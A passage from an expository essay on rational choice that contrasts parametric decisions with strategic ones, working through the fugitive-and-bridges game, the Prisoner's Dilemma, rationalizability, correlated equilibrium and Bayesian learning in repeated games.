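# Rational choice in fixed environments and among agents that respond

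## Choosing against nature and choosing against other agents

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should do when its results depend on its own actions and on chance. Game theory covers cases where the results also depend on what other agents do. An agent here is anything that selects among options to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* that the two theories differ in where the odds come from. They come from outside in decision theory, as "moves of nature", while in game theory an agent has to work them out by asking how the other agents will reason, as those agents do the same about it. Until the 1940s economists had no mathematics for this mutual dependence and treated it as a complication of ordinary choice under risk.

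### Three bridges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a traveller who wants only to cross a river alive and can choose among three bridges. The first is safe, the second has falling rocks that kill one traveller in ten, and the third has cobras that kill one in five. The traveller can learn these odds by watching the rocks and snakes, since neither will behave differently to mislead an observer. The safe bridge is then obviously the best choice, followed by the rocks and then the cobras. If the safe bridge is a day's hard hike upstream, the traveller must weigh the hike against a 10% chance of death, but the choice is still of the same kind. Such a choice is called *parametric* because the agent can treat everything outside itself as fixed, or as random with odds that are known or can be estimated.

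The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is on the far bank. She shoots him if she is waiting at the bridge he takes; otherwise he escapes her. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he considers the one with the rocks. But she can anticipate that and wait there, so he considers the one with the cobras, which she can anticipate too. She can reproduce any argument that singles out one bridge for him, and once she has, that bridge is the worst of the three. She has the same trouble, since he can avoid any bridge that she has a compelling reason to guard. This is a *strategic* choice, meaning that the outcome depends on others who act on what they expect the chooser to do.

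The solution is for both to randomise, with carefully chosen odds. Take the pursuer first. The fugitive survives a bridge if its hazard spares him and she is somewhere else. If one bridge gave him a better chance than the others he would always take it, and she would gain by guarding it more. She therefore sets her probabilities of waiting at the safe, rocky and cobra bridges (p₁, p₂ and p₃, which add up to 1) so that his three chances come out equal:

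1 × (1 − p₁) = 0.9 × (1 − p₂) = 0.8 × (1 − p₃)

The fugitive has to leave her without a favourite place to stand. What she gains by guarding a bridge is the chance that he takes it and would have survived its hazard, so he makes that product the same for all three. With f₁, f₂ and f₃ for his probabilities of crossing at each:

1 × f₁ = 0.9 × f₂ = 0.8 × f₃

| Bridge | Chance that the hazard spares him | Pursuer waits here | Fugitive crosses here |
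|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 49/121 (about 40%) | 36/121 (about 30%) |
| Rocks | 90% | 41/121 (about 34%) | 40/121 (about 33%) |
| Cobras | 80% | 31/121 (about 26%) | 45/121 (about 37%) |

He survives with probability 72/121, about 59.5%, whichever bridge he rolls. He now uses the bridge that was plainly best when he was alone the least, and the cobra bridge the most, though he gets no pleasure from danger. His chance of survival would fall to about 56.7% if he ignored the hazards and rolled a fair die, because a pursuer who knew this would always wait at the safe bridge.

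As long as the pursuer keeps to her odds, every bridge gives the fugitive the same 59.5% chance of escape, so he has no positive reason to follow the dice when he chooses. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, discuss this old objection to the solution, which is stronger if randomising takes time or attention. They also describe another reading, in which the odds describe a large population of fugitives who each pick a bridge. On either reading, the odds matter because the pursuer would exploit any habit she could detect in fugitives. If the hazards on the bridges were the only danger, there would be no need to randomise.

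### Crusoe and the trader

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory with a 1944 book, and near its beginning they compare a trader with Robinson Crusoe. Crusoe, alone on an island, has certain goods and wants, and tries to get as much satisfaction as he can. The calculation may be long, but it is an ordinary maximum problem, because he controls every variable that matters apart from things like the weather. The weather follows statistical laws, so he can assign probabilities to it and maximise his expected satisfaction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the facts Crusoe faces "dead" because none of them reflects another person's will.

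A trader wants to gain as much as possible, but the result depends partly on what other people do. The trader is trying to maximise a function but controls only some of its variables. Other people control the rest, and each of them is trying to maximise something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that this is not a maximum problem of any kind, and that classical mathematics had no method for it.

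The natural reply is to treat other people like the weather, recording what they do and maximising against the frequencies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's objection is, in essence, that a statistical description fails when it is needed if it leaves out people's reasoning. The trader's action depends on what the trader expects of the others, and their actions depend on what they expect of the trader. Suppose the fugitive finds a logbook showing that the pursuer has waited at the safe bridge 60% of the time and at each of the others 20%. Against those frequencies the rocky bridge is best, with a 72% chance of survival. But if the pursuer knows that he has the logbook, she can do the same calculation, and the recorded frequencies will no longer describe her behaviour. The objection is strong against raw frequencies but weaker against probabilities that already take the other side's reasoning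 into account, and some later theorists accordingly treat another player's choice as one more uncertain fact.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern distinguished two ways in which an economic problem can grow. If Crusoe has a hundred more goods to allocate, his problem gets larger but remains the same kind of problem. Adding a neighbour changes the kind of problem he faces, and adding a second neighbour changes it again.

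Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that very large numbers of participants would make the problem simple again, but they did not count this as a result. In a market of millions, each trader's influence might become negligible, so that everyone would face fixed prices, much as Crusoe faces a fixed environment. Physicists find a gas of some 10²⁵ particles far easier to handle than the solar system because they can use statistics instead of tracking individual particles. But they built that statistical theory on a theory of two, three and four bodies, and economists had no such theory for two, three and four traders. Large numbers alone also guarantee little, since traders can combine into unions, cartels and cooperatives, leaving a few large blocs to do the bargaining.

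The Crusoe picture does hold when economists assume perfect competition. Firms enter and leave the market freely until competition has removed all profit, and no firm is large enough to move the price. A wheat grower with a ten-thousandth of the market can look up the price, compare it with her costs and decide how much to plant. She need not wonder what her neighbours expect her to plant, because it doesn't affect what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each producer in such a market can treat the rest as passive features of the environment, and that a monopolist facing many small customers is in much the same position. Two rival sellers can't treat each other this way, because each seller's output affects the price the other receives. A choice can therefore be parametric even when many other agents are present, provided that none of them has reason to respond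 to this particular chooser.

### The standard dilemma

Most of the vocabulary of game theory fits on one small example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each can *cooperate* with the other suspect by staying silent or *defect* by confessing, and neither knows what the other has chosen. With one common set of payoffs the game looks like this, the first player's payoff standing first in each cell:

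| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are *utilities*. They rank outcomes for one agent, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes depend on chance, as at the bridges, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive those sizes from the gambles an agent would accept. Comparing one agent's utilities with another's is meaningless. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen stress that the payoffs must include everything, apart from beliefs, that could affect the choice. A suspect who cares about the other's years in prison has different payoffs and may be in a different game. "Self-interested" therefore means only that an agent maximises its own utility, whatever that includes. An agent's *own reward* is its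 individual payoff or, for a program that learns, its training signal. This reward may differ from what the agent's owner or designer wants.

A *best response* is the choice that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. The agent usually has to guess what they will do, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a best response to a belief: the action with the highest expected payoff under the probabilities that the agent assigns to the others' choices. Suppose the first player thinks that the second will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + 1(1 − q), which is 1 + 4q. Defecting earns 1 + q more, so it is the best response for any value of q.

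One action *strictly dominates* another when it gives the agent a better result whatever the others do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here, so cooperation is not a best response to any belief about the other player. Almost all theorists agree that a rational agent avoids strictly dominated actions, though they agree on little else about rational play.

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player would gain by changing policy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the standard prisoner's dilemma. It gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated, and neither has made a mistake. Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who promises to cooperate would still get 5 by breaking the promise if the other cooperates.

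The dilemma is an unusually easy game because it can be solved by dominance alone. Other games have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, which Grüne-Yanoff uses in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each decide whether to keep pursuing a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for a hare. The stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, so telling each hunter to best-respond does not determine which equilibrium they should play. In the bridge game, the only equilibrium is the one in which the players use dice to pick a bridge. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

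A *policy* (game theorists usually say "strategy") is a rule that says what an agent does after each possible history. In the standard prisoner's dilemma there is no history, so a policy is just an action or a probability for each action. If the second player instead chooses after seeing the first player's move, the second player has four policies that don't involve chance: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first player's move, or do the opposite.

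A second player who waits and then takes the higher payoff will defect in either case, getting 5 instead of 3 if the first player cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the first player defected. The first player can foresee this, so they compare 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defect as well. If the second player is replaced by a machine that copies the first move, the first player compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The payoffs in the table are the same in both cases, but the second move depends on the first in a different way.

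### Four kinds of environment

The copying machine differs from both the rocks, which fall whatever anyone does, and the pursuer, who reasons. A classification that the social theorist Jon Elster applies to biological evolution in *Ulysses and the Sirens* helps to place it. Elster distinguishes three kinds of environment. A parametric environment stays the same while a population adapts to it. An exogenously changing environment, such as a shifting climate, changes for reasons unconnected with the population. A strategic environment consists of other organisms that are also evolving, though Elster also calls it "quasi-strategic" because he regards real strategy as a human capacity. A population may never settle if its environment keeps changing for outside reasons. When organisms are adapting to one another, it makes sense to ask whether they could all reach a stable state together.

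The same distinctions apply to choosers. A cliff that erodes, gradually raising the risk from rocks from 10% to 15%, is an exogenously changing environment. The traveller has to keep re-estimating the risk rather than trust old figures, but the cliff erodes at the same pace whichever bridge the traveller prefers. The pursuer is a strategic environment. The copying machine requires a fourth category, an environment that reacts to the chooser by a fixed rule and has no aims of its own.

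Suppose the machine plays the standard dilemma over many rounds, each time repeating its opponent's previous move. The chooser can treat this *rule* as given, just as the traveller does the 10%, even though everything the machine does depends on the chooser and it can look like an opponent with a mind. The chooser needs to keep track only of their own last move, which determines what the machine does now. Each action then has two known effects, a payoff in this round and a starting point for the next. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, steady defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on, and alternating between the two averages 2.5. A chooser with a long future therefore cooperates, for the same kind of reason that a farmer leaves a field fallow. Soil also reacts to treatment, and Crusoe could have coped with it. This is a parametric problem with memory. A chooser who didn't know the rule could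 still discover it by trying different patterns and recording the results, because the rule never changes.

Suppose the machine is replaced by a person who has copied her partner's moves for a hundred rounds because she thought this would keep him cooperating. If she becomes convinced that he will cooperate whatever she does, she no longer has a reason to copy him, and defecting earns her 5 a round instead of 3. Her record is good evidence of how she responds to the policy he has followed so far. Unlike the machine's record, it is poor evidence of how she would respond to a different policy, which he needs to know if he is thinking of changing his.

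Whether an opponent counts as fixed depends partly on how much of its rule the chooser can find out. If an opponent revises its rule mechanically, say by copying for fifty rounds and then defecting for good, a chooser who knew this could add a count of rounds to its memory and would again face a parametric problem. This approach does not work when the opponent's rule depends on the chooser's own policy, because the opponent forecasts the chooser or knows how it reasons. The chooser then cannot hold the opponent's behaviour constant while comparing its own policies, since the opponent would behave differently against each one. A *responsive agent* is another agent whose policy changes with what the chooser does, is expected to do, or is.

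### What "rational" can mean

In a fixed environment, the instruction "maximise your own reward" determines a single policy, ties aside. The question is whether it still does so among agents that respond, and what an agent that follows it can and cannot achieve. Much of the difficulty arises because "rational" can refer to at least three different standards.

An agent may be rational in the weak sense that it best-responds to its beliefs. A fugitive who is sure that the pursuer is at the safe bridge, and who takes the rocky bridge instead, meets this standard even if she is waiting for him at the rocky one. Each of the three bridges is a best response to some belief, so he cannot use this standard to choose one until something else determines what he ought to believe.

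A policy may also be rational in the sense that it belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. No agent can bring about an equilibrium alone, because it depends on everybody's policies together. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunters going after the stag is a better equilibrium than both going after hares, but a hunter who goes after the stag catches nothing if her partner goes after hares.

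The remaining standard compares whole policies by what each would earn given how others respond to it. If the second player in the dilemma moves after the first and stays free to choose, the first player expects defection and both end with 1. If the second player could show in advance that it will copy the first player's move, the first player would cooperate and both would earn 3. But once the first player has cooperated, the second would earn 5 by defecting and only 3 by copying, so the best policy to be known for requires an action that is not a best response when it is taken. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, address this kind of tension by contrasting "act rationality", choosing the best action in each game, with following a rule of thumb across several games when opponents may observe the rule. They closely connect act rationality with a condition they call "Stackelberg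 stability", under which no player can gain by playing first.

In the bridge problem, the fugitive's equilibrium strategy is also the best policy for him to be known for. Even if the pursuer learned the fugitive's odds in advance, though not the roll of the dice, the fugitive could do no better than to choose the three bridges with probabilities 36/121, 40/121 and 45/121, and he would still survive 59.5% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma with a second mover, the equilibrium strategy and the best policy to be known for are different. Caring more about one's own reward does not decide between them, because the player who copies the first mover and the player who defects both want the larger payoff.

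## Treating other players' choices as uncertain facts

A player can assign a probability to each thing an opponent might do, then maximise expected utility. Crusoe treats the weather this way, and a fugitive who trusted the pursuer's logbook would be treating the pursuer the same way. A player with no such record can still base the probabilities on an opinion about the opponent. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, name R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa among the first to suggest this, in a 1957 textbook. If the method works, strategic choice is only parametric choice under an unusual kind of uncertainty.

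### Acts, states and consequences

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of choice without known odds in 1954. A *state* is a full description of everything that matters to the chooser but is outside their control. A *consequence* is what the chooser ends up with, and an *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Savage's theory has seven postulates about preferences among acts. One, *ordering*, requires the chooser to rank all acts without cycles. Under another, the *sure-thing principle*, the choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same consequence. As Hammond explains in *Rationality in Economics*, the seven postulates together determine a single set of probabilities for the states and a utility function whose zero and unit are arbitrary. The probabilities are *subjective*, meaning two reasonable people may hold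 different ones.

The scheme goes wrong if the act influences the state. Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to lock up at night, where the trouble of locking counts as a loss of 1 and a burglary as a loss of 50. If the risk of burglary is 2% with the door locked and 20% with it unlocked, the expected losses are 2 and 10, so locking is better. But if the shopkeeper treats "burglary" and "no burglary" as fixed states, leaving the door unlocked looks better by 1 in each. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) makes the general point that when an intelligent adversary observes a decision, the probability of the event has to be conditional on that decision. The shopkeeper can also define the states as rules the burglar might follow, which the lock does not affect: "break in regardless", "break in only if the door is unlocked" and "never break in".

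The standard theory of choice under uncertainty seems to apply unchanged to a game that two players play once, choosing at the same moment. Neither sees the other's move, so neither can influence it (though a move may still be evidence about what a similar player is doing). The first player's options are the acts, the second player's options are the states, and the payoff table lists the consequences. In the stag hunt, a hunter who thinks her partner will go for the stag with probability q compares an expected payoff of 2q from hunting stag with a payoff of 1 from hunting hare, and hunts stag if q is above one half.

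The same method applies to a small market, the *output game*. Two firms choose how much of the same good to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. (If the total exceeds 12, the price is negative and the firms pay to get rid of the goods.) A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(12 − x − y), which is largest at x = 6 − y/2. If the firm is unsure about y, it can replace y with its expected value, because for any fixed x, profit falls in a straight line as y rises. A firm that expects its rival to produce 2 should produce 5, and one that expects 8 should produce 2. Savage's postulates do not determine which firm has the better forecast.

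### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (*Management Science*, 1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player faces an ordinary decision problem and should maximise expected utility given whatever probabilities he or she assigns to the other players' choices. As the philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their case in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, no norm of rationality determines what a player should believe about the others. Whether they are rational, and whether they think the player is, are empirical questions, like questions about their goals. Rational players may therefore fail to reach a Nash equilibrium without anyone making an error. Aumann and Dreze add that Kadane and Larkey wanted players to get their probabilities from fields such as cognitive psychology rather than from game theory.

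The economist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He wrote that the solution concepts of game theory describe rational action among players who all expect each other to be rational. Anyone who rejects these concepts, he argued, ignores the information that the other players are rational and expect rationality.

Suppose a firm in the output game expects its rival to produce 10, and so produces 1. Kadane and Larkey would accept this if the firm had evidence for it; perhaps the rival's manager has a habit of flooding markets. But the rival would earn more by producing 6 than 10 whatever the first firm did, so a firm that knows its rival maximises profit contradicts itself if it expects 10. Harsanyi is right on this point, but it doesn't follow that the firm should expect the equilibrium output. Kadane and Larkey are surely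 right that a firm should find out whether its rival is rational rather than assume it.

### What shared rationality rules out

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which strategies rational players could choose, in papers that *Econometrica* published in July 1984. Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) assumes that players treat each other's choices as uncertain events, and that it is *common knowledge* that they all obey Savage's axioms. This means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strategy is *rationalizable* if a player can justify it with a belief about the others' choices, justify those choices with beliefs the others might hold, and continue this way without contradicting the assumptions. With two players, the rationalizable strategies are those that remain after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies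 until no more can be deleted.

In the output game, producing more than 6 is never a best response, because 6 is the best output even for a firm that has the market to itself. A firm that knows its rival won't produce more than 6 will produce at least 3. If it also knows that its rival has reasoned this way, it expects the rival to produce between 3 and 6, so it produces at most 4.5.

| What the firm takes into account | Outputs it might choose |
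|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 to 12 |
| It maximises its own profit | 0 to 6 |
| Its rival does too | 3 to 6 |
| Its rival knows that the firm does | 3 to 4.5 |
| One level more | 3.75 to 4.5 |
| One level more | 3.75 to 4.125 |
| All further levels | 4 |

Each step halves the range, and only 4 survives every step. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, since 4 is the best response to 4, but reaching it did not require assuming an equilibrium. Tan and Werlang later gave a complete account of how many rounds of deletion players can carry out, given how far their knowledge of one another's rationality extends. Each firm would earn 18 if both produced 3, but a firm that expected the other to produce 3 would produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. The firms are therefore much like the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma.

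Bernheim shows that the result no longer holds when a third firm enters. The best response is now 6 minus half the combined output of the other two. As before, no firm produces more than 6. But two rivals can together produce anything from 0 to 12, and the best responses to that range run from 6 down to 0, so no further outputs can be ruled out. The equilibrium is 3 each, yet a firm can justify any output from 0 to the monopolist's 6. This supports Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that a second neighbour changes the problem again.

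In some other games, the procedure eliminates nothing even with two players. In *matching pennies*, each player shows heads or tails; one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. The matcher can play heads because she expects heads from him. She expects that because she thinks he expects tails from her, and he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him. He would choose tails if he expected heads from her, which brings the chain back to its start. Every choice appears in this loop, so every choice is rationalizable, as are all three bridges. Bernheim also reports a game suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is never worse than naming anything else, and it is the only sensible answer. But 50 beats 51, and 51 beats 52, so a player can justify 50, or any other number,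 by an endless chain of expectations.

Bernheim concludes that players need some shared psychology, as well as rationality, to settle on a Nash equilibrium. Thomas Schelling's puzzle about two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place illustrates this. Two natives tend to choose Grand Central Station, and two tourists the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place stands out, even though both people are just as rational.

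### A common prior

Robert Aumann proposed in 1987 that rationality does lead to an equilibrium, though a looser one than Nash's, if the players start from the same probabilities. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a chance device picks an action for each player, each player learns only their own, and nobody gains by disobeying. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both press on, they get nothing. A device chooses with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields". A driver told to press on knows that the other has been told to yield, so pressing on brings 7 and yielding only 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or press on, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pressing on. Both therefore obey and average 5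 each, compared with about 4.67 if they randomised separately in equilibrium.

Aumann's theorem does not need a device to instruct the players. It assumes a list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player knows and does. The players share one probability distribution over the list, the *common prior*, and differ only in their private information. If every player maximises expected utility in every state, the resulting pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium. This is because an action that is best given the player's information in every state where the player chooses it is also best on average over those states. A player instructed to take that action would therefore have no reason to disobey, which is what correlated equilibrium requires.

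This argument depends heavily on the common prior, as matching pennies shows. Without it, the matcher may be 90% sure that her opponent will play heads, while he is 90% sure that she will play tails. Both then choose heads and expect to win 0.8 of a penny on average, although one player's gain is the other's loss. A common prior rules this out. A player who best-responds to any belief expects at least zero, and the two expectations must cancel out on average across the states, so both must always be exactly zero. That happens only if each player always thinks heads and tails equally likely, so the common prior allows only one belief in a game where any choice is rationalizable without it.

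Defenders of the common prior assumption, including Harsanyi and Aumann, argue that people who pooled all their information would end up with the same probabilities. But Savage's postulates allow people with identical information to disagree, and two poker players often each expect to win the other's money. Hammond finds the assumption implausible for a game that people play only once, unless some equilibrium stands out, because they have had no chance to learn what the others tend to do. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, challenges the theorem on different grounds, arguing that every game with imperfect information violates an essential condition for Bayesian rationality. Even a player who accepts the common prior may not know what to do. The drivers' game, for example, has many correlated equilibria, including one in which the first driver always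 yields and one in which the second always does.

### When a bet changes the game

It is also unclear whether Savage's theory applies to games. Savage derives a person's probabilities from their preferences among acts, many of them hypothetical. For example, we can measure how likely someone thinks rain is by offering them a prize if it rains and asking for the lowest chance of the same prize in a lottery that they would accept instead. The offer doesn't affect whether it rains, but a prize that depends on an opponent's move may well affect which move the opponent makes.

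Aumann and Dreze illustrate this with three games. In the first game, both players do best when the first player plays Bottom and the second plays Right. The second game adds a side bet that pays the first player 8 if the second player plays Left. The third game also pays the second player 8 if the first player plays Top.

| Moves | Original game | First player has a bet | Both have bets |
|---|---|---|---|
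| Top, Left | 1, 1 | 9, 1 | 9, 9 |
| Top, Right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom, Left | 0, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

For a given belief, the bets don't change either player's best response. In all three games the first player should choose Top only if she thinks Left is at least seven-eighths likely. But a bet meant to measure how likely she thinks Left is may change that belief. Bottom and Right is the obvious outcome of the original game, while in the last one Top and Left pays both players more. Under Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria, players choose Bottom and Right in the original game and Top and Left in the last. Hiding the bet helps little, because an opponent who suspects one is already playing a different game.

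Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, pressed a related objection further. Mariotti proved that two of the less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory, and called for "a divorce" between game theory and individual decision theory. A small guessing game gives an idea of how ordering can fail. The chooser picks A, B or C. The opponent guesses which, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The chooser's payoffs are:

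| | Opponent guesses A | Opponent guesses B | Opponent guesses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Chooser picks B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chooser picks C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that only A and B are available, and that the opponent knows it. A rational opponent will not guess C, and A has a higher payoff than B against either remaining guess, so the chooser takes A. By the same reasoning, she takes B when the options are B and C, and C when they are A and C. Her preferences form a cycle, which would be inconsistent in a fixed environment, since one set of probabilities for the three columns gives one ranking of the three rows. Here the cycle is good play, because the opponent's guess depends on which options the chooser has.

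There are at least two serious replies. Hammond describes one by Pierpaolo Battigalli, who imagines a clone of the player standing outside the game. The clone faces a copy of the player's decision and can bet on everyone's moves without affecting them, like a small gambler at a horse race. Savage's theory applies to the clone, and the player will do whatever the clone does. Aumann and Dreze avoid hypothetical acts by asking the player to rank only the strategies she really has, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over both. If a stag hunter is indifferent between going after the stag and a 70% chance of the payoff from catching it (with nothing otherwise), then her probability that her partner will cooperate is 70%. This method finds her probability without offering her a bet on her partner. Aumann and Dreze prove that mild conditions on such rankings imply that the player has utilities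 and probabilities and maximises expected utility. They admit that they have no fully satisfactory way to observe the rankings, since confining a player to two strategies to see which she picks also changes the game.

These replies successfully defend expected utility within a single game. The guessing game is consistent with them, since in each version the chooser has a sensible belief and maximises against it. But she can't carry that belief from one version to the next. If a ranger closes the safe bridge, the rocks on the second bridge will still kill one traveller in ten, but the probability that the pursuer waits there will not stay at 41/121 once the pursuer hears of the closure.

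### Building a belief about an opponent

Once a player has a belief about what the others will do, "maximise your own reward" picks out an action, ties aside. The strategic difficulty is in forming that belief. Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation for games*, hold that players can state such beliefs in the same way as beliefs about anything else, with some allowance for dependence between acts and states. A more elaborate approach is *adversarial risk analysis*, a set of methods for problems such as auctions and counter-terrorism. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes it, the analyst puts probabilities on the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning, then solves the problem from the opponent's side to obtain a distribution over the opponent's actions. In the example in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019),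 a bidder called Brenda treats her rival Charles's bid as a chance event. She can estimate the bid from his past bids on similar items, an expert's opinion or her own judgement.

The method accepts Harsanyi's point that an opponent's reasoning is evidence, but it does not require all players to share the same publicly known probabilities, a requirement that *Insider threat modeling* (2019) calls unrealistic. It also takes less work, since in a simple simultaneous game with five players the analyst needs four probability distributions, one for each opponent, instead of the twenty that Harsanyi's approach would need. But the analyst has to decide how deeply the opponent thinks, and whether the opponent is also modelling the analyst.

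In the output game, a manager might think the rival is equally likely to produce 3, because it expects the manager to produce a monopolist's output of 6, or 4, because it has followed the whole chain of reasoning. The average is 3.5, so the manager produces 4.25. A second manager, sure that the rival will produce 4, produces 4, and a third, sure that the rival will produce 3, produces 4.5. All three are maximising their own expected profit. The rival's past outputs would help to show which manager has the better model, provided that the rival has not been revising its own forecasts.

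## Whether rational learners can predict one another

The rival in the output game may also be learning from the manager's past outputs. Suppose two agents play the same game repeatedly, each choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff for itself and updating its forecast of the other after every round. A standard argument for Nash equilibrium is that such players will learn to play an equilibrium, even if nobody assumes one at the start.

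### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that this happens under one condition on the players' beliefs. Each player knows their own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's, and values later rounds somewhat less than earlier ones. Each also starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the policies the other player might be following. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so the prior covers how the other player might react and learn. Each player picks a policy that is best against their prior. After each round, they update the prior by Bayes's rule, multiplying the weight of each policy by the probability it gave to the move just seen, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

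The condition is that the prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive weight, however small, to the policy the other player is really following. Kalai and Lehrer also proved the result under a weaker condition called *absolute continuity*, which requires only that a player gives positive probability to every set of infinite histories that has a positive chance of occurring.

A tiny grain is enough because it limits how many bad forecasts a player can make. Suppose the true policy involves no chance and has a prior weight of 1/1000. The player's forecasts then always give the whole sequence of moves seen so far a probability of at least 1/1000, because the true policy alone contributes that much. Each time the player gives the actual move a chance of 50% or less, this probability falls by at least half. Ten such rounds would bring it down to 1/1024 or less, so there can be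 at most nine. A similar argument covers policies that randomise. The player's forecasts *merge* with actual play, meaning that in the long run they are about as good as those of someone who knew both policies.

A player who maximises against a nearly correct forecast is nearly best-responding to what the other player really does. But she may still be wrong about what the other would do in situations that never arise. Kalai and Lehrer show that rewriting the policies in those unreached situations to match the players' beliefs gives an equilibrium with almost the same play. They conclude that play eventually comes close to that of an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy.

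### One round of updating

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the theorem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a family of policies that differ only in when they stop cooperating. A simplified version needs three policies. The *grudger* cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. The *quitter* cooperates in round 1 and defects from then on. The third policy always defects. Suppose that a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now, and that the other player cooperates in round 1.

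| Policy | Weight before round 1 | Chance of cooperating in round 1 | Weight after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grudger | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Quitter | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Always defect | 20% | 0% | 0% |

If the other player cooperates again in round 2, the grudger is the only possibility left and the forecast is exact. With this prior, cooperating as long as the other does has an expected discounted total of about 22.0, versus 13.2 for defecting at once. The best policy is therefore to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, which is the grudger's policy. If both players have this prior, each follows a policy that the other considered 60% likely, and they cooperate forever.

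If each player instead assigns a probability of 5% to the grudger and 95% to constant defection, defecting at once has an expected payoff of 10.2 and cooperating 10.05. Both defect from the start, and each sees the other defect, as forecast. The theorem covers this case too, although the players earn 1 a round instead of 3. If each had assigned 6% to the grudger, both would have cooperated.

### Policies that nobody expected

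The example works because the best policy against such a prior is one of the three policies. Leike and colleagues point out that this is no longer true if their family also includes tit-for-tat, which is the copying machine's rule with cooperation as its first move. Suppose each player thinks the other is equally likely to be a copier or a constant defector. The best policy is to defect in round 1. If the other player also defected, the player keeps defecting. If the other cooperated, it must be a copier that will defect next, so the player cooperates from then on, accepting a payoff of 0 in round 2. This policy is worth 19.65, slightly more than the 19.5 from cooperating in round 1, but neither a copier nor a constant defector follows it.

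If both players reason this way, both defect in round 1, and each wrongly concludes that the other is a constant defector. Both then defect forever, as each now forecasts. Either could have done much better by acting like a copier. Cooperating in round 1, defecting in round 2 and cooperating from then on would have earned 0, then 5, then 3 a round. Neither player's beliefs had a grain of truth, but their forecasts came true because play never reached the situations in which those beliefs were wrong.

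In matching pennies the forecasts themselves can fail. John Nachbar gives an example in a 1996 version of the paper containing his main theorem. Each player initially thinks that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin each round. A player with this prior could learn to predict any of these three policies, but none of them is a best policy, because none uses what the player learns. One best policy for the matcher is to start with the side she thinks her opponent is more likely to play, and then repeat his first move forever. The corresponding policy for her opponent is to start with the side he thinks she is less likely to play, and then play the opposite of her first move forever.

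Suppose both players' priors lead them to start with heads. The matcher wins round 1 and continues with heads, but her opponent switches to tails and stays there, so she loses every later round. Of the opponents she considers possible, only the coin-tosser could produce one head followed by a string of tails, so she keeps giving tails a 50% chance.
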